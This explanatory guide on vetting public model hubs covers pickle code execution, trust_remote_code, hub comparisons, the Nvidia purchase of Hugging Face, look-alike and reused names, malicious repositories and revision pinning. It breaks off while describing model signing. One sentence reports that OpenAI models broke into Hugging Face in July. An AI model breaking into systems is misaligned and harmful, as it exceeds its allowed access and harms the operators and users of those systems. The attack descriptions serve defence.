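# Vetting public model hubs and registries: provenance, moderation, vulnerability response and licence controls

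## Model hubs, internal registries and what happens when a model is loaded

A model hub is a public website where people upload trained AI models and other people download them. The uploads are mostly weights, the numbers a model learns in training, plus the smaller files that software needs to use them. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub. In September 2026 it had more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies using it, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post in which Nvidia's chief executive announced a deal to buy the company. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about 2.1 million models for January. If the two counts are comparable, the site was gaining well over 3,000 models a day, far too many for staff to check by hand.

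An internal registry is an organisation's own catalogue of models, with versions and approval records. Usage varies, and Siddiq and colleagues use "model registry" to mean a hub. For vetting, the difference is who can add a model. Almost anyone with an account can publish on a hub, but a registry can have an entry rule. Cloudsmith, which sells private registries, gives an example in *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*. The example policy rejects any Hugging Face model unless the hub's own security scan has finished and returned "SAFE", so its protection depends on how reliable that scan is.

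On a model hub, a publisher uploads a model, an operator runs the site, and a user downloads and loads the model. Siddiq and colleagues describe the trust between them as roughly circular. Users trust the operator's interface and default settings, the operator trusts publishers to follow safe practices, and publishers rely on the operator to isolate and verify what they upload. All three can therefore act reasonably even though nobody has inspected the files.

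### What a model repository holds

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder whose history is recorded by the version-control system Git. The weights take up most of the space. A very large model's weights are split across several files, with an index that maps each named parameter to its file. The repository also has a configuration file, usually `config.json`, which contains the number of layers, the vocabulary size and similar settings. Software builds an empty model from those settings and then fills it with the weights.

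A language model also needs a tokenizer, the rules for splitting text into the numbered pieces that the model takes as input. Chat models need a chat template as well, which wraps a conversation in the exact markers used in the model's training. These markers vary between models, as NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* illustrates with Gemma 4 and LFM2.

People can read about a model in its model card, a README page that explains what the model does and how its makers trained it, and find the terms of use in its licence field. The publisher fills in both, so users should read them as the publisher's claims.

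Some repositories also contain Python files. Researchers who invent a new kind of layer cannot describe it in a configuration file if no library has code for it yet, so they ship the code with the weights to save users from rebuilding the architecture by hand. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python configuration file. Their sample script turns on the setting that lets such files run. The code may become unnecessary once a library supports the architecture. The list of supported architectures in Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* now includes DeepSeek V3, the design that R1 uses, so current versions of the company's Transformers library have their own code for it.

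Finally, the repository has a revision history. Every change creates a commit with a 40-character identifier, which refers to one exact state of all the files.

### One load command, step by step

A user can start all of this with one line of Python that calls the Transformers function `from_pretrained` with a repository name such as `google-bert/bert-base-uncased`.

The repository name has two parts, an account and a model. The library looks for that repository on the hub, or reads from disk if the user gives the path to a local folder. A user who loads from the hub is trusting that the account belongs to whoever its name suggests and that nobody else has gained access to it.

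Next the library needs a revision. The default is `main`, the branch that normally carries the newest commit, so the same line of code can fetch different files on different days. The user is therefore trusting everyone who can write to that branch, now or later. Pinning, which means passing a commit identifier instead, removes the need to trust later changes. Hugging Face's *Loading models* recommends pinning for models that come with their own code, but the same reasoning applies equally to any weights file that can run code.

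The files then go into a cache on the user's disk. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*, the cache names each file by its digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes. A separate folder for each revision contains links to those files. In the documentation's example, two revisions of a small model differ only in their README, so both link to the same 321 MB weights file and the disk holds it only once.

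When a program asks for the model again, the library works out the commit, finds the path in that revision's folder and follows the link. The documented lookup doesn't recompute the digest. The file's name gives the expected digest, but somebody with write access to the cache could change the contents without changing the name. On Windows machines without symbolic links, the cache holds plain copies whose names don't give the digest. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* describes a command, `hf cache verify`, that compares cached files with the hub's checksums, but somebody has to run it. Loading a cached model therefore means trusting the network, any mirror or proxy along the way, and everyone who can write to the disk.

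Once the files are in place, the library reads the configuration, where a field called `model_type` selects the class of model to build. That class is usually part of Transformers, so the only modelling code that runs is code the user had already installed, and the user is trusting the library's maintainers. If Transformers has no such class, the model needs the repository's own Python files, which run only if the caller has set `trust_remote_code=True` (the default is false). The publisher's code then runs on the user's machine with the same privileges as any other program that user starts. Hugging Face advises turning the setting on only for repositories the user trusts and whose code the user has read.

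This rule has had at least one gap. Until June 2026, Transformers ran custom text-generation code from a local folder even if the caller had not enabled `trust_remote_code`, because it treated local folders as trusted. The commit note in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* describes the fix. The gap matters for organisations that copy models from a hub to a shared internal drive, because those copies are local folders.

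Finally, the library builds the model's structure and loads the trained weights into it. It uses the safetensors format if the repository offers it. Older repositories may have only pickle, in which case the user is trusting the publisher's weights file much as they would trust a program.

### Why a model file can act as a program

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to files, and PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, still saves in it by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows one by one to rebuild the object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that some of these instructions import a function by name, and another calls the function with arguments from the file. Pickle allows this because rebuilding an object can require calling the code that constructs it. But the format doesn't limit the file to harmless functions, and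 Python has built-in functions that run text as code. In Hugging Face's demonstration, a doctored file prints a taunt when opened and then returns the original data intact. A real attacker would leave out the taunt, so the user would get a working model and no sign that the file had run other code.

Storing weights requires hardly any of this. A modern PyTorch file is an archive in which the pickle part describes the structure, while the numbers usually sit beside it in separate raw files. This allows the weights-only setting, the default since version 2.6, to restrict what the pickle reader can do. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the restricted reader can build only tensors (arrays of numbers), some basic types and any classes the user has put on an allowlist, and it cannot import anything while loading.

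Ordinary weights load as before, but a model saved as one whole Python object now fails to load. mikaylagawarecki told PyTorch developers about this before the switch in *BC-Breaking Change*. The error message suggests either allowlisting the missing class or turning off the `weights_only` setting, which is quicker. An organisation can block the second option by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, which overrides every load call in a program. PyTorch warns that a file can still cause a denial of service and that memory corruption may still be possible.

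Other formats avoid pickle or try to. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares formats by whether the file alone is enough to restore the model and whether it contains code or only a description. The table applies both criteria to the formats a user is most likely to meet.

| Format | What the file can express | What must come from elsewhere | Can opening it run code? |
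|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, unrestricted | Almost any Python object | Often nothing; custom classes need their definitions | Yes, by design |
| Pickle, weights-only | Tensors and basic types | The architecture | Not by design; crashes and memory corruption remain possible |
| Safetensors | Tensors and a description of them | The architecture, tokenizer and chat template | Not by design |
| GGUF | Tensors and metadata, including the chat template | A program that implements the architecture | Not by design |
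| ONNX | Weights and a graph of predefined operations | A program that runs the graph | Unlikely; add-on libraries widen what it can do |
| Keras (`.keras`) | Weights and a layer-by-layer description, which may embed Python bytecode | Usually nothing; custom layers need their definitions | Yes with safe mode off; safe mode is meant to block it |

A safetensors file has a simple structure, with a header of at most 100 MB in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by the raw numbers. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format for distributing models on the hub. PyTorch's own load function has opened these files directly since version 2.13, released in July (PyTorch, 2026). GGUF is for people who run models on their own computers. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes it as a single file that holds metadata and tensors for a lightweight C and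 C++ framework, so Python isn't needed. Because the metadata is stored with the tensors, a reviewer who wants to see the chat template has to look inside the weights file.

ONNX and Keras files also store the model's architecture. ONNX describes it with a limited set of operations. The documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing a model, but recommends it only for running models, not training them. Keras is more permissive because its Lambda layers can wrap arbitrary Python code. A setting called safe mode, on by default, is supposed to block these layers, but Digregorio and colleagues found ways to run code with safe mode on.

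Files that can restore more of a model by themselves generally seem to give attackers more opportunities, because they have to describe more computation. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, is an exception. Its models all share one fixed structure that the library already contains, so a plain JSON file is enough to restore a model for use.

Storing weights in safetensors does not by itself make a repository safe. As Digregorio and colleagues point out, a weights-only file does not include the code for the architecture, so the user still has to get that code from somewhere and trust it. If it comes from unread Python files in the same repository, the user has gained very little.

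### Three routes of attack

Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways that harmful code in custom Python files can reach a user. The same routes work for a pickle file.

The simplest attack is a malicious upload. An attacker copies a harmless model, adds a payload and publishes the result from a new account as an improved or compatible version. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring Hugging Face. They also cite the security company Protect AI, whose scans had flagged 51,700 models by April 2025, but that count covers "unsafe or suspicious" issues and is a poor measure of how many of the models were attacks. Pinning does not protect against a malicious upload, because the pinned version already contains the payload.

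A hijacked account is harder to notice because the attacker uses a respected publisher's stolen password or access token to change files in the real repository. The repository keeps its correct name, high download count and any verification badge, and users are more willing to enable `trust_remote_code` for a source they know. Anyone loading from `main` gets the attacker's files, while users who pinned a revision from before the break-in keep getting the old ones.

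An attacker can alter model files on a mirror or proxy, or replace them in a cache after download, without changing the hub's copy, so inspecting the original repository will not reveal the tampering. Because the altered copy stays on disk, it can run again on later loads without a network connection. Comparing file digests with a trusted record detects the change, provided the attacker cannot also edit the record. An internal registry needs the same check because one altered file there would reach every system that loads from the registry.

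## What to assess in a hub, and how the main hubs compare

A model hub's operator decides who can upload, which files to scan and how to handle reports of harmful models. An organisation that downloads from the hub has no say in these decisions, but it can find out what they are before its staff depend on it. It can then do some of the work that the hub doesn't.

### An assessment sheet

The sheet below has eleven items. The assessor should record the source and date of the evidence for each answer, because operators change their practices without telling every user.

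| Item and question | Acceptable evidence | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Upload: who can publish a model? | A published rule, with review before publication or checks after every upload | Anyone can publish and nobody checks |
| Identity: how does the operator confirm who owns an account? | A described procedure and a visible mark on accounts that passed it | Any account can use any free name |
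| Scanning: what does the operator scan, and when? | Named scanners, run on every change, with a result for each file | No documented scanning, or one scan at first upload |
| Warnings: what does a user see before a model's code runs? | A clear warning and a default setting that refuses | No warning, or one that comes too late |
| Moderation: what does the operator remove? | Written rules, a way to report models and a record of removals | Rules with no sign that anyone enforces them |
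| Vulnerability response: what follows a report of a dangerous file? | A security contact, a target response time and notices to people who downloaded it | Silent removal, or only a general support form |
| Licence data: what are the terms of use? | A licence field, the full licence text and the name of any base model | An empty field, or one that contradicts the text |
| Audit logs: who changed a model, and who in the organisation fetched it? | Logs the customer can export, with account, revision and time | Download totals only |
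| Ownership: who controls the operator, and what else do they sell? | A named owner and contractual notice of a change of control | An undisclosed owner |
| Jurisdiction: which governments can order removals or disclosure? | A contract that names the legal entity, governing law and storage location | No identifiable legal entity |
| Exit: would production keep running if the hub closed? | Internal copies, and a successful test without the hub | Production systems download from the hub at every start |

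"Not documented" should count as a failing answer until the operator replies. An operator may well scan files without saying so publicly, but it could also stop scanning without anyone outside noticing.

A hub that fails on some questions may still be usable, because the organisation can fill some gaps itself. If the operator doesn't scan files, the organisation can scan them, and it can keep its own copies in case the site closes. But only the operator can check who registered an account or tell everyone who downloaded a file that it was dangerous. Weak answers on identity and vulnerability response should therefore count against a hub more than weak answers on scanning.

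### Open upload and review before publication

On a hub with open upload, such as Hugging Face, a model appears when its publisher uploads the files, and any checks come afterwards. OpenMMLab, a family of open-source computer-vision projects, instead requires a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer must read and accept before users can get it.

Reviewing uploads leaves a hub with far fewer models than open upload does. Siddiq and colleagues found 16 repositories on OpenMMLab. OpenCSG, which has open upload, hosts around 200,000 models, and Hugging Face had about ten times as many. The gap is very large even though one OpenMMLab repository can hold many models.

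Review also takes time. According to Siddiq and colleagues, a single landmark release often leads to thousands of derivatives, such as compressed or further-trained versions. A small team of maintainers could not review them all while people still wanted them. Open upload makes them available immediately, along with any flaws in code copied from the base model.

It is hard to tell how much safety the slower route adds. Maintainers can read code but cannot read weights in the same way, and someone checking whether a contribution works may not look for anything hidden. Siddiq and colleagues ran malware-pattern rules over the repositories in their study, and 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 matched at least one rule, compared with 7% on Hugging Face. Most of the OpenMMLab matches were for generic signatures and audio file formats, which are very weak evidence of malware, so the higher rate is not a strong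 argument against review.

PyTorch Hub's reviewed list can give less protection than it seems to. Digregorio and colleagues explain that publishers submit models to the official list by pull request, while the models themselves stay on GitHub. The owner of a listed repository can therefore change it later. PyTorch's loading command also accepts any public GitHub repository, listed or not.

An organisation can combine approaches, for example by downloading from an open hub and reviewing only the models it intends to use, which may be a few dozen out of millions.

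### Two comparisons of the main hubs

Siddiq and colleagues used the hubs' official documentation to compare five hubs, including ModelScope, which is run by the Chinese company Alibaba. The answers in their table date from early 2026 at the latest, so an assessor should confirm them before relying on them.

| Hub | Admission | Scanning by the hub | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Open upload, then automated scans | Malware, pickle files and leaked secrets; two outside scanning services | Banners, scan results on files, verified badges |
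| ModelScope | Open upload | None documented | About custom code, after download only |
| OpenCSG | Open upload, optional content moderation | None documented | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review pull requests | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Open, no automated check | None documented | A prompt asking whether to trust the repository |

Hugging Face has by far the fullest row. Its scans run each time a publisher pushes changes. They use ClamAV to look for malware, PickleScan for risky instructions in pickle files, and TruffleHog for passwords and keys that publishers have left in by mistake. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog supply further scanners.

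Some of its other protections are narrower than they look. A verified badge confirms an organisation's identity but does not mean that anyone has audited its models. The site shows a banner when a model needs `trust_remote_code`, but the code snippets on model cards include no warning about that setting, so a user in a hurry could easily copy a snippet without seeing the banner.

None of the five hubs provides a full sandbox, an isolated environment that confines a model's custom code while it loads, so users have to provide that isolation themselves.

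Digregorio and colleagues classified a partly different set of hubs by whether each documents its own security measures, and found that only Hugging Face did.

| Hub | Where the models are | Main format | Documented protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | On the hub | Any | Malware, pickle and secret scanning; outside scanners |
| Kaggle Models | On the hub | Any | No explicit measures; relies on isolated notebooks and standard formats |
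| PyTorch Hub | On GitHub | Any | No explicit measures; runs Python from the repository |
| TensorFlow Hub | On Kaggle since 2023 | SavedModel | No explicit measures |
| Keras Hub | On the hub | `.keras` | No explicit measures |

The two studies agree about scanning, but both relied on what operators publish, so a hub that scans files without disclosing it would look the same in these tables as one that never scans. The studies differ on PyTorch Hub because Siddiq and colleagues credit it with the trust prompt, which comes from PyTorch's loading software on the user's machine. Digregorio and colleagues count only what the hub does, and find no protection.

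Kaggle's main protection is that its cloud notebooks are isolated, so a harmful model opened in one should have trouble reaching the user's own computer. An organisation that downloads the model to its own servers loses that protection.

TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub rely mostly on controlled file formats, which seems a poor substitute for checking files. TensorFlow's own developers describe SavedModel as insecure for untrusted models. The `.keras` format depends on a safe mode that Digregorio and colleagues bypassed. They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting when it loaded files in its older HDF5 format. In response to that report, Google's security team said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, although the Keras developers did fix the flaw.

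Hugging Face should not get too much credit for its scanning either, since the same researchers got working exploits past it. Still, a scan that catches only known attacks is better than none, and users can see the result.

Neither study covers Nvidia's NGC catalogue, the curated catalogues of cloud providers, or Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers. An organisation that uses one of these has to fill in the sheet from the operator's documents and its contract with the operator. With a curated catalogue, it should ask what the curators check and whether they check again when the publisher releases a new version. A catalogue that copies a model once may protect users if the publisher's account is later hijacked, but it may keep serving a flawed version after the publisher has fixed it.

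### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

An owner can change a hub's prices, search ranking, removal rules and use of download records. This now matters to Hugging Face's users because Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion will go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to share awards for employees who join Nvidia, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. The German broadcaster DW reports that the founders and all staff plan to stay, so the scanning and moderation teams may change little at first.

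Huang promised in the announcement that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every builder. He also promised that developers would be able to choose their own frameworks, clouds and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to build on the site or deploy from it. As noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face* points out, these commitments are in a blog post. The post doesn't specify how long they last. It also doesn't cover search ranking or download data, so Nvidia could use either to its own advantage without breaking these promises.

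Hugging Face's founders used to be wary of depending on Nvidia. In 2025 the company reportedly turned down a $500 million investment because it would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder (Nusca, *It's official*, 2026). Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm also hold stakes, having joined the most recent funding round (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face*, 2026). Nvidia's acquisition will buy out these competitors, which had an obvious reason to object if the hub favoured Nvidia.

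The catalogue also creates a conflict of interest. Nvidia has released more than 500 models on Hugging Face and calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data there. After the sale, Nvidia would scan, rank and moderate its own models alongside those of its competitors.

For organisations that download models, the most concrete worry is probably what download data reveals. In Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, the Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra expects Nvidia to see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the technology press does. A company's downloads can also reveal what it is working on. Fetching each model once into an internal registry reveals less than letting every machine download its own copy.

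There are also reasons to expect Nvidia to keep its word. The portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek told Axios that Nvidia gains when models get cheaper, because more of the money then goes to chips. Michael Monaghan, an investor, argued that developers stay on the site because it is neutral. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the deal will spread power that companies selling access to closed models now hold, according to Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal*. Nvidia's money could also pay for better security, which would be welcome after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July.

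Nvidia expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027, but the US Justice Department is asking questions about it. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says officials want to know whether Nvidia would control a key distribution point for AI and could use it to hurt rivals. The department has been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years. 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese-language account of the Reuters story, says it is also examining Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep access open there too, so its record since then may indicate how it treats such promises. The inquiry does not show wrongdoing and may never lead to a lawsuit.

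The position in Europe is less clear. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, writes that regulators there are scrutinising the neutrality pledge, and that ten civil society organisations have urged European competition authorities to investigate because they fear Europe could swap dependence on other countries' models for dependence on Nvidia's chips. But the European Union normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in turnover there, and Hugging Face's worldwide annual revenue is about $150 million. The Union did review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a startup also below the threshold, and Nvidia appealed. The European Court of Justice is due to rule in December 2026, which could affect whether regulators can take up the Hugging Face deal.

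Until the sale closes, an assessor should record Hugging Face as independent, with a change of owner pending. The assessor will need to reread the terms of service and privacy policy afterwards.

### The sheet applied to Hugging Face and OpenMMLab

Hugging Face and OpenMMLab are useful to compare because they differ on the first item, who can publish. In the table, "Ask" means that neither comparison settles the question, so the operator has to answer it.

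| Item | Hugging Face | OpenMMLab |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Pass: open, with scans on every push | Pass: maintainers review contributions first |
| Identity | Partly: badges cover only verified organisations | Ask: review of a contribution may not include its author's identity |
| Scanning | Pass: named scanners and visible results | Fail: none documented |
| Warnings | Partly: banners and a safe default, but no warning in code snippets | Fail: none documented |
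| Moderation | Ask for removal rules and records | Partly: maintainers can refuse a model; ask about later removals |
| Vulnerability response | Ask | Ask |
| Licence data | Partly: a licence field that the publisher fills in | Ask |
| Audit logs | Partly: Git history shows changes; ask about download logs | Partly: pull requests show changes; ask about download logs |
| Ownership | Partly: buyer known, neutrality terms only in a blog post | Ask who employs the maintainers and pays for hosting |
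| Jurisdiction | Partly: a New York company; check the contract | Ask |
| Exit | Pass if the organisation keeps its own copies | Partly: copies also need OpenMMLab's loading library |

Hugging Face does better on this sheet, partly because more people have studied it. The answers for Hugging Face also describe the site as a whole, and a model from an unknown account lacks the assurance of a verified badge. An organisation using the site needs to put most of its effort into choosing publishers and individual models.

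OpenMMLab's maintainers have already done some of that selection, so the organisation's main job is to inspect what they may have missed. The hub documents no scanning, and Siddiq and colleagues found that its models rely almost entirely on custom code. The organisation should therefore scan the weights and run the code in isolation before adopting a model, even though a maintainer has approved the contribution.

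Both hubs pass the exit item only if somebody has prepared for the exit. Hugging Face's download library uses the hub's address by default, as noze notes, so a program that gives only a repository name will go there unless someone changes the setting. A simple test is to block that address on a test system, empty the local cache and start the production software. Any model that fails to load still depends on the hub.

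## Checking who published a model and which version is fetched

A model's Hugging Face page shows which account published the model, whether that account has a verified badge, and how popular the model is. Attackers can easily fake some of these signals, and none of them is evidence of what the files do. Comparing them with the real publisher's announcements can still expose an impostor.

### Account names and badges

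Hugging Face doesn't let two accounts share a name, so `google-bert` refers to only one account at any given time, but the name doesn't prove who runs that account. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes how people register names similar or identical to those of well-known organisations to exploit their reputation. An identical name may be available if the real organisation never joined the hub or joined under a different name.

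A verified badge is better evidence of who owns an account. To get one, an organisation must show Hugging Face that it controls a web domain, according to *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023). A user who already knows the company's web address can be fairly confident that the account belongs to that company. The badge doesn't cover the files, so a verified company can still publish a dangerous file by mistake.

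Few organisations had a badge when the 2023 study came out, and the study suggested that this made impersonation easier. If many genuine publishers still have no badge, users can't treat a missing one as a warning.

### Downloads, likes and trending rank

Hugging Face counts downloads on its own servers. According to its *Models Download Stats*, it counts requests for certain "query files", so a model split into many files isn't counted several times. However, *Publisher Analytics* says that the figures include repeat downloads by the same user. An automated test that fetches a model on every run can add hundreds of downloads, and so can a script written to make a model look popular. All-time totals can apparently fall from one day to the next, as a user reported in the forum post *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

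A like shows only that an account clicked a button, and one person can control hundreds of accounts. Fake activity can also push a model up the trending list, which is meant to show what is popular now.

That seems to be what happened in May 2026 with a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The genuine model, which OpenAI released in April, finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). The fake was in a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered it, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that it reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

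HiddenLayer concluded that the numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits. Another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fit neither pattern. This evidence is indirect, but it's hard to think of an innocent explanation. It also means nobody can tell from the download count how many people ran the malware.

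The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, that script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Since users started the script themselves, leaving `trust_remote_code` off would not have protected them. Anyone who compared the page with OpenAI's would have seen the wrong account and the extra instruction.

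### Look-alike names

*TypoSmart* (2025), a paper on detecting look-alike software packages, attributes attacks that use such packages to the major package registries' permissive naming rules, which let people claim unregistered names.

Researchers compared 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones and identified 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes. About 160 of these (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful characteristics. The researchers also examined 127,011 organisations and found 302 whose names followed a squatting pattern. About 14 of those (4.8%) showed explicit malicious intent.

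The figure of 1,574 therefore counts suspected fakes, most of which may be harmless. But the method could also miss many fakes, because it looked only for imitations of 100 models. A copy of a specialised or newly released model may not resemble any of them.

Look-alike models are also hard to detect by spelling. A small change to a familiar package name is a warning sign in ordinary software, but in a model name a changed digit may just mean a different size, and derivatives usually include the name of their base model. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) concludes that conventional detection will catch some attacks on model names and miss others, though it could not cite a real case on Hugging Face at the time.

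HiddenLayer has since found six more repositories, under an account called `anthfu`, that contained nearly the same malicious script as the fake Privacy Filter. Their names, such as `DeepSeek-V4-Pro` and `Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF`, have no misspellings and look much like those of thousands of legitimate copies and derivatives.

### The fake Qwen2 models

Attackers don't always need a famous account name either. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language account of research by Pluto Security, describes 31 malicious repositories published through seven Hugging Face accounts. The campaign began in September 2026 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers with the programs Xinference and GPUStack. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's language model Qwen2.

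The most popular one, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained a script instead of a model. The script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. By 28 October the repository had 28,412 downloads, and Hugging Face's automated scans had not flagged it.

Pluto's researchers warn against counting each download as an infected server. They estimate that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which is less than 20 cents per download, so few of the downloads probably led to a miner that ran for long. In one case, nine machines that seemed to belong to the same cluster started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

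According to Antipov, the script ran if the user had enabled `trust_remote_code`. OSV's *CVE-2026-76841* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that Xinference enabled this setting in its own code and offered no way to turn it off before version 2.12.0. Users of older versions could therefore run the script just by choosing the wrong repository name.

Following a link from the publisher's own website or announcement is a better way to find a model on a hub than searching by name or browsing the trending list. The reviewer can then record the exact account and repository for other staff to copy. If the publisher doesn't link to the hub, a matching name is weak evidence of who published the model, however many downloads it has. The files still need a review, because this check only establishes who published them.

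### When somebody else registers a deleted name

A correct model reference can become dangerous later. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, shows that when a Hugging Face account is deleted, its name becomes available again. Anyone can register it, create a repository with the same name as before and upload different files. Old code that fetches `Author/ModelName` then downloads the new account holder's model.

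If the owner deletes the account, the model disappears and programs that need to download it fail. Somebody may notice the failure before an attacker takes the name. Users get less warning if the owner first transfers the model to another account, for example after a company merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. If the old account is then deleted and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's repository takes priority over the redirect. Users see no interruption, so they have no obvious reason to check.

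Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and puts a green tick beside those Google has verified as deployable. Several models were still verified although their publishers' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model that would open a remote connection to them, and got into the container that Vertex AI used to run it. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. They also found several exposed models on Kaggle and thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

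Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publisher account no longer exists and blocks customers from deploying them. This should stop most attacks of this kind on Vertex AI, though the scan could miss a name that somebody claims between scans. The researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face but report no comparable change at either company, and in September 2025 they wrote that the risk still existed. An organisation assessing a hub should therefore ask, as part of the identity check, whether the operator reserves deleted names.

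It can also look for exposed references in its own code. Saraf and Balassiano recommend searching everywhere a model name might appear, including default settings and comments. For each name, somebody should check that the account still exists and that the hub doesn't redirect the request to another account. A redirect is harmless while the original owner still controls the old account, but replacing the old name with the new one is safer.

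### Pinning a revision

Pinning is the main technical defence against files changing behind a familiar name. The code below loads a model without a pin and then with one.

```python
from transformers import AutoModel

# Before: loads whatever "main" contains today
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-org/example-model")

# After: loads the revision that somebody reviewed
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
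    "example-org/example-model",
    revision="0123456789abcdef0123456789abcdef01234567",
)
```

The long string stands for a commit identifier, which a reviewer can copy from the repository's history. Git computes the identifier from the files and their history, so in practice an attacker can't substitute different files under the same identifier. The `revision` setting also accepts a branch or tag name, but those can be moved to another commit, so they don't pin the version.

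A program has to pin every call that fetches files. The tokenizer usually has its own `from_pretrained` call and needs the same `revision` value. If a model takes its custom code from another repository, the program has to pin that code separately with the Transformers setting `code_revision`.

The table compares what a user gets with and without a pin.

| Event | Loading from `main` | Loading a pinned revision |
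|---|---|---|
| An attacker hijacks the account and changes the files | The attacker's files | The earlier files |
| An attacker registers a deleted account's name | The attacker's files | Normally an error, because the new repository lacks that commit |
| The user chose a look-alike model | The fake | The same fake |
| The first download was already malicious | Malicious files, unless the publisher has replaced them | The same malicious files every time |
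| A script in the repository fetches a program from another site | Whatever that site provides today | Whatever that site provides today |
| The publisher fixes a security flaw | The fixed version | The flawed version, until somebody changes the pin |

Somebody who found `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` and pinned its newest commit would have pinned the version containing the miner. Pinning also doesn't show who made the files, which a cryptographic signature is meant to do.

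The fake Privacy Filter could also get around a pin because its script fetched instructions from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change what the pinned script did without changing anything in the repository. To prevent this, an organisation has to find the script in review or block the program's internet access.

Pinning can also help unintentionally. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned about 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The title's victim count is probably too high because it includes every download. Two of the models, from an account called Mir2k, had a Windows trojan hidden at the end of the model file, in a section that the software running the model never reads. The trojan could do nothing until something extracted and started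 it.

On 26 November 2026 the attacker updated the chat template, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The model then began every reply with a command to unpack and run the trojan. Users who had pinned an earlier revision would have had the trojan on disk but not the new template, while those who first downloaded and pinned the model a day later would have had both.

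Pinning a version doesn't preserve access to it if the publisher deletes the repository, so production systems still need internal copies. Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying a repository before copying it.

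## Signatures, lineage and bills of materials

A pinned revision gives the same files on every download, but the user still can't tell whether the supposed publisher made them. A digital signature can provide evidence that the publisher did. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that covers all of a model's files, whatever their format.

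1. The signing tool computes a digest for each file. A common choice is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest. OMS borrows the layout from in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, which pairs each name with a digest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
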